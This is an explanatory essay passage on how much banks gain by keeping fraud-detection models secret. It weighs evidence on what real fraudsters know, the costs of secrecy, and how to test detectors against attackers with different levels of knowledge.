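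Someone other than the attacker may hold the information. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir's *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (1990) considers an outsider, the "maven", who knows something relevant to a game he doesn't play in. It describes all the outcomes he could bring about by passing on information, and uses them to calculate what his information is worth. A former employee who could sell a detector's parameters to an attacker, or warn the bank that someone has them, would be in a similar position. In the example, the attacker would pay up to 800 euros for the knowledge if he were sure the bank would not hear of the sale, but would refuse it even for free if he expected the employee to tell the bank.

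## What a bank gains by keeping its detector secret

A former employee can sell a detector's parameters only if the bank has kept them secret. Security researchers disagree about how far a bank should rely on that secrecy. Some would test every detector against an attacker who already has a copy, while others think such attackers are too rare for this to be the standard test.

### Should a bank assume that the attacker knows everything?

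In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has everything except the key. Computer scientists call this idea "no security through obscurity". Employees leave, contractors make copies and outsiders work out the detector's rules from its decisions, so a bank may not notice when it has lost a secret. The result of a white-box test doesn't depend on the bank's guess about what has leaked.

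Lunghi and colleagues cite this principle in *FRAUD-RLA* but argue that card fraud is a special case. They grant that a skilful attacker could obtain any piece of information, for example by manipulating an employee, but think such thefts are unlikely to happen on a scale that seriously threatens fraud detection. For this reason, and because the trained weights change over time, their simulated attacker doesn't know the weights. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) takes a similar view of network intrusion detection and criticizes earlier reviews for ignoring how modern models keep changing.

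A detector has no exact equivalent of a cipher's key. Keys are random, so an attacker who learns last month's key learns nothing about this month's. A detector's parameters come from customers' payments, which change slowly, so retraining replaces the parameters without making them unpredictable. In the 2020 Milan study, a surrogate model trained on payments about two years older could still pick out many frauds that got past the detector.

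The argument about scale also applies more to some kinds of knowledge than to others. An attacker who spies on customers' devices has to collect each payment history separately, but a stolen feature list works against every customer until the bank redesigns its features, as does a stolen model until the bank retrains it. The white-box attacker in the 2023 study had a current copy of the model after every update, which in practice would take repeated thefts or an accomplice inside the bank. Paladini and colleagues call their black-box and gray-box settings more realistic, though they point out that banks face well-organized criminal groups, some with state backing. Such a group might be able to pay an accomplice.

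A white-box test estimates how much an informed attacker could take, but not how often one will appear. In the 2023 study, the black-box attacker took about 185,000 euros on average and the white-box attacker about 514,000. If one attack in ten were white-box, the average loss per attack would be about 218,000 euros, and a bank that budgeted 514,000 for every attack would expect more than twice its actual losses. If one in 100 were white-box, the average would be about 188,000. The bank still needs the 514,000 figure to judge whether it could absorb the loss from a single insider.

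### What real fraudsters seem to know

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradient attacks or similar methods from research. They then studied a commercial phishing detector that, in July 2022, could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing samples. Experts had to check these by hand. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades. They conclude that real attackers "use simple tactics".

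This evidence would miss a page that an attacker had prepared with a good surrogate model to look clearly legitimate, because those 9,000 samples had uncertain scores, close to the detector's threshold. Incident reports can miss such attacks too, because a bank that discovers a fraud sees the payment but not how the attacker prepared. The researchers ended their conference talk by saying that they could not yet prove the claim in their title.

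Later work hasn't supplied the missing evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, most of them from a public list kept by the research organization MITRE. Academics carried out several of these attacks without malice, and several wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wants.

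Attackers may know a lot about a detector without computing gradients. The screening attack in the Milan experiments needs only a surrogate model's classifications, so none of this evidence rules out that attack.

Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that most fraudsters don't adapt their first payment with a stolen card to the cardholder's past behaviour. But criminals do buy information about their victims. *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (2020) describes a criminal service that sells stolen profiles of internet users, with login details, cookies and the "fingerprints" websites use to recognize a person's device and behaviour.

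Campobasso and Allodi (2023), in *Know Your Cybercriminal*, monitored one such market for 161 days in 2021 and estimated its revenue over that period at $540,000 to $715,000. Of the 11,357 profiles they sampled, 1,193 sold within about a day of appearing. The average asking price was $21. The listings gave the victim's country, browsers, cookies and stolen logins, but no information about how any bank scores payments.

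The number and type of stolen logins in a profile had only a limited influence on whether it sold. Campobasso and Allodi suggest that buyers care more about what a victim is worth than about how many ways there are to reach the money. A second login may therefore add little to the first.

These low prices also suggest that failure may cost an attacker less than the thousands of euros per account assumed in the earlier examples. If he can replace a lost account cheaply, he has less reason to pay for knowledge that would help him keep it. But a stolen profile is only one of his expenses, since he also needs an account to receive the money.

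Some fraudsters probe payment systems on a large scale through enumeration attacks, in which they submit many guessed card details to find out which are valid. Visa (2025) described this as a popular method. Visa blocked 13% more distinct enumeration attacks over six months, according to its *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026). Losses from enumeration fell 16% between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025 (Help Net Security, *The new economics of fraud*). These attacks mainly test whether a card works, so they aren't good evidence that fraudsters are learning how a detector scores payments. Lunghi and colleagues (2023) wrote that fraudsters might test a detector with many stolen cards, but did not report a case.

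Michael Jabbara, who works on payment risk at Visa, says AI now lets people commit frauds that once required deep technical skill. The main examples in coverage of Visa's report are impersonation and manipulation, in which criminals pressure customers into making payments themselves. These criminals may need to know very little about the detector. AI might also make a surrogate model easier to build, but it wouldn't by itself supply the bank records needed to train one.

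### What is most worth protecting

The experiments support only part of a ranking.

| What could leak | What the experiments show | How long it stays useful | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working copy of the detector | Complete knowledge brought the largest gains, but no bank study varied the parameters or threshold alone | Mainly until the next retraining | Highest |
| Victim history | No Milan study varied it alone | Until the payments drop out of the detector's time windows | High, by judgement |
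| Training data | Little gain in 2020, for an attacker who already had older payments from the same banking group | Possibly years | High, by judgement |
| Feature list | Usually a small gain alone, but a larger one for gradient attacks and for attackers with far fewer features than the bank | Until the bank redesigns its features | Lower |

Only the top and bottom of the table are based on experiments, and those experiments don't show which part of a working copy matters most. The threshold may deserve as much protection as the parameters, since it determined whether the attacks on loan applications succeeded.

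The victim's payment history ranks high because an attacker can't calculate most of the aggregated features without it. The bank also can replace a model but not a customer's past payments, and malware on the customer's device can expose those payments even if the bank's own systems are well guarded.

Training data contain many customers' histories, so an attacker who gets the data may get those histories too. The 2020 study tested an attacker who had both, so its results don't show which is more useful. The feature list may also be more useful to an attacker who has the data, so a bank that has already lost its data should treat its features as more sensitive than the table suggests.

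### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes it harder for honest customers to learn why the bank blocked a payment, or to correct a mistake. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does little to change this. It gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the high-risk AI systems it lists. The list includes credit scoring but excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the right doesn't normally cover a blocked payment. Customers may still have rights under other laws, such as data-protection law.

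Secrecy can also make a classifier less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied a lender whose applicants can change some of their details, at a cost, to improve their chances. The lender expects this and sets a stricter standard, on the assumption that applicants know the rule. If the rule is secret, they have to estimate it from decisions they have seen. Write *f* for the lender's classifier and *f̂* for the applicants' estimate of it:

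price of opacity = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

A lender's error rate can depend on whether applicants respond to their estimate of its rule or to the real rule. If the error rate is higher when they respond to their estimate, the lender would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan requests from an online lending platform. Keeping the rule secret raised the lender's error rate by about nine percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few decisions, and by about four points when each had seen 4,096. Applicants change their details only as much as they think necessary, so a small error in their estimate of the rule can leave them just short of approval. When applicants had few decisions to learn from, the lender refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under a published rule. One applicant would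 have qualified with her true details, but most of her contacts had been refused, so she changed her details and was refused too.

The result doesn't carry over directly to fraud. Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy changes the outcome only for people whom the lender would accept under a published rule and refuse under a secret one. The price of opacity is therefore

share who deserve acceptance − share who don't

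where both shares count only the people whose outcome changes. If fraudsters adapt their payments to the detector and honest customers don't, the first share is zero. The price then can't be positive, and secrecy either reduces the bank's errors or makes no difference.

Honest customers sometimes adapt to a detector. For example, a customer on holiday who wrongly concludes that her bank blocks an entire country may change how she pays and trigger another alarm. Suppose that, for every 100,000 payments, secrecy stops 20 additional frauds but blocks 50 additional honest payments. The bank makes 30 more errors, so the price of opacity is positive. But if a missed fraud costs as much as 100 false alarms, roughly the weighting in the 2023 study, secrecy prevents losses equal to 2,000 false alarms and adds only 50 false alarms. A bank should weigh the cost of each error instead of relying on the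 error rate alone.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Ghalme and colleagues quote an earlier warning that outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. They mention a German campaign that collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the country's main credit score.

A bank can give some explanations without revealing much. If it tells a customer it blocked her payment because the recipient was new, it reveals a feature that even the black-box attacker in the 2020 study had guessed. Her exact score or the threshold would be more useful to an attacker. The bank could also show more to independent testers than to the public. Apruzzese and colleagues found that researchers have few real systems to test, and they recommend releasing system diagrams and rewarding people who report weaknesses.

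### How to test a detector fairly

To measure how much secrecy protects it, a bank has to compare attackers who differ only in what they know about its detector. Other differences can distort the comparison, as they can in research on image classifiers. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that researchers have compared attacks with different settings and different numbers of calls to the target model, which can unfairly favour one attack.

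The bank can start by dividing knowledge of the detector into four parts: the features, the training data, the victim history, and the model itself with its threshold. Testing every combination would take 16 attackers. A smaller design has ten:

- one attacker with none of the four parts, who trains his surrogate model on another bank's payments and different kinds of fraud
- four attackers who each have one part
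- four attackers who each lack one part
- one attacker with all four.

The bank doesn't need to test attackers who have the model but not the features, since they couldn't run it. The 2020 study omits the attacker who lacks only the model. An attacker who lacks only the training data should do as well as one with everything until the bank retrains, so comparing the two is a useful check on the experiment. The bank should also test an attacker whose copy of the model is one or more updates old.

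All the attackers should have the same goal, preferably to maximize net profit. The evaluator can tune each attack on one group of victims and measure it on another, so that no attacker benefits from having seen the test victims. The better-informed attacker must also be allowed to use the less-informed attacker's plan. If he still earns less, the likely reasons are chance and a poor choice between the two plans.

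Each attacker should get the same victims and, in the first round, the same number of attempts. A second round can let attackers submit fewer frauds, because part of the value of knowing the detector is knowing when not to submit one.

Since no one knows exactly what a lost account costs an attacker, the evaluator should calculate net profit for a range of costs and report where the ranking of the attackers changes. If the evaluator first leaves out the price of the knowledge, the difference in profit between two attackers is the most that the extra knowledge could be worth to a buyer who would attack this way.

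The attackers' working time matters too. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

Confidence intervals would show which differences could be due to chance. If two attackers face the same *n* victims, the evaluator can subtract one attacker's profit from the other's for each victim. With *d̄* for the average difference and *s* for its standard deviation, an approximate 95% interval is

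*d̄* ± 1.96 × *s*/√*n*

The calculation should count victims rather than individual frauds, because frauds against the same account affect one another. If *s* were 10,000 euros, 90 victims would give an interval of about ±2,100 euros per victim. In the 2023 study, the gray-box attacker's average lead over the black-box attacker was only about 180 euros per victim. Narrowing the interval to ±180 euros would take roughly 12,000 victims. The evaluator should also retrain the detector several times, because the formula doesn't cover chance differences between training runs, only those between victims.

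The bank can then report both the losses to the attackers it considers most likely and the highest loss at any level of knowledge, which need not come from the white-box attacker. It should compare defences in the same way. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence can be valuable even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, since they are more common. The retraining defence by Paladini and colleagues cut the amount stolen by such attackers by 77%, but the amount stolen by the white-box attacker by only 59%, so a white-box test alone would have understated its benefit against the more common attackers.
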